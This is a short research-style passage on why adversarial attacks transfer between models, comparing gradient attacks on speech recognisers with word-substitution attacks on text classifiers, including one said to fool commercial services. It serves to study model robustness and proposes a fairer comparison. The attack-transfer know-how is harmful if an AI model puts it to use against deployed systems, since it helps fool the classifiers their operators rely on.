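Discrete input cannot be the only cause of the limits outside images. Audio recordings are nearly continuous, and gradient attacks on them work every time when the attacker has full access to the model. Yet in tests by Abdullah and colleagues, attacks designed to produce a chosen phrase did not transfer at all between large speech recognisers. Their smaller experiments are the best evidence because they kept the type of input the same and changed only the output. This raised the transfer rate from 42% to 99% in one case and lowered it to 4% in another.

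Discrete input does not prevent transfer either. SEP-Attack changed whole words without using a gradient and fooled most of the models it targeted, including two commercial services, on most texts. Even if a good share of those successes turned out to have changed the text's meaning, the success rate without them could still be well above zero.

The comparison between text and speech is uneven because most of the text attacks needed only one wrong label, while the early speech attacks had to produce an exact phrase. When a review has only two possible labels, any error gives the attacker the label they want. A phrase of four numbers from one to nine has 6,561 possible values, so producing a specific one is more like a targeted attack on an image classifier with thousands of classes. Targeted examples made on a single image model also rarely transferred in early tests. When speech attackers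 accepted any error and started from a closely related model, their attacks transferred well too.

The discreteness of text still makes attacks harder in other ways. Attackers have fewer possible edits, and different tokenizers can turn the same edit into different inputs. A fairer test would compare sound and text classifiers that have the same number of labels and surrogates equally similar to their targets. It would count only text changes that readers judge to preserve the meaning. If attacks on sound still transferred better, that would be stronger evidence that discreteness itself weakens transfer.
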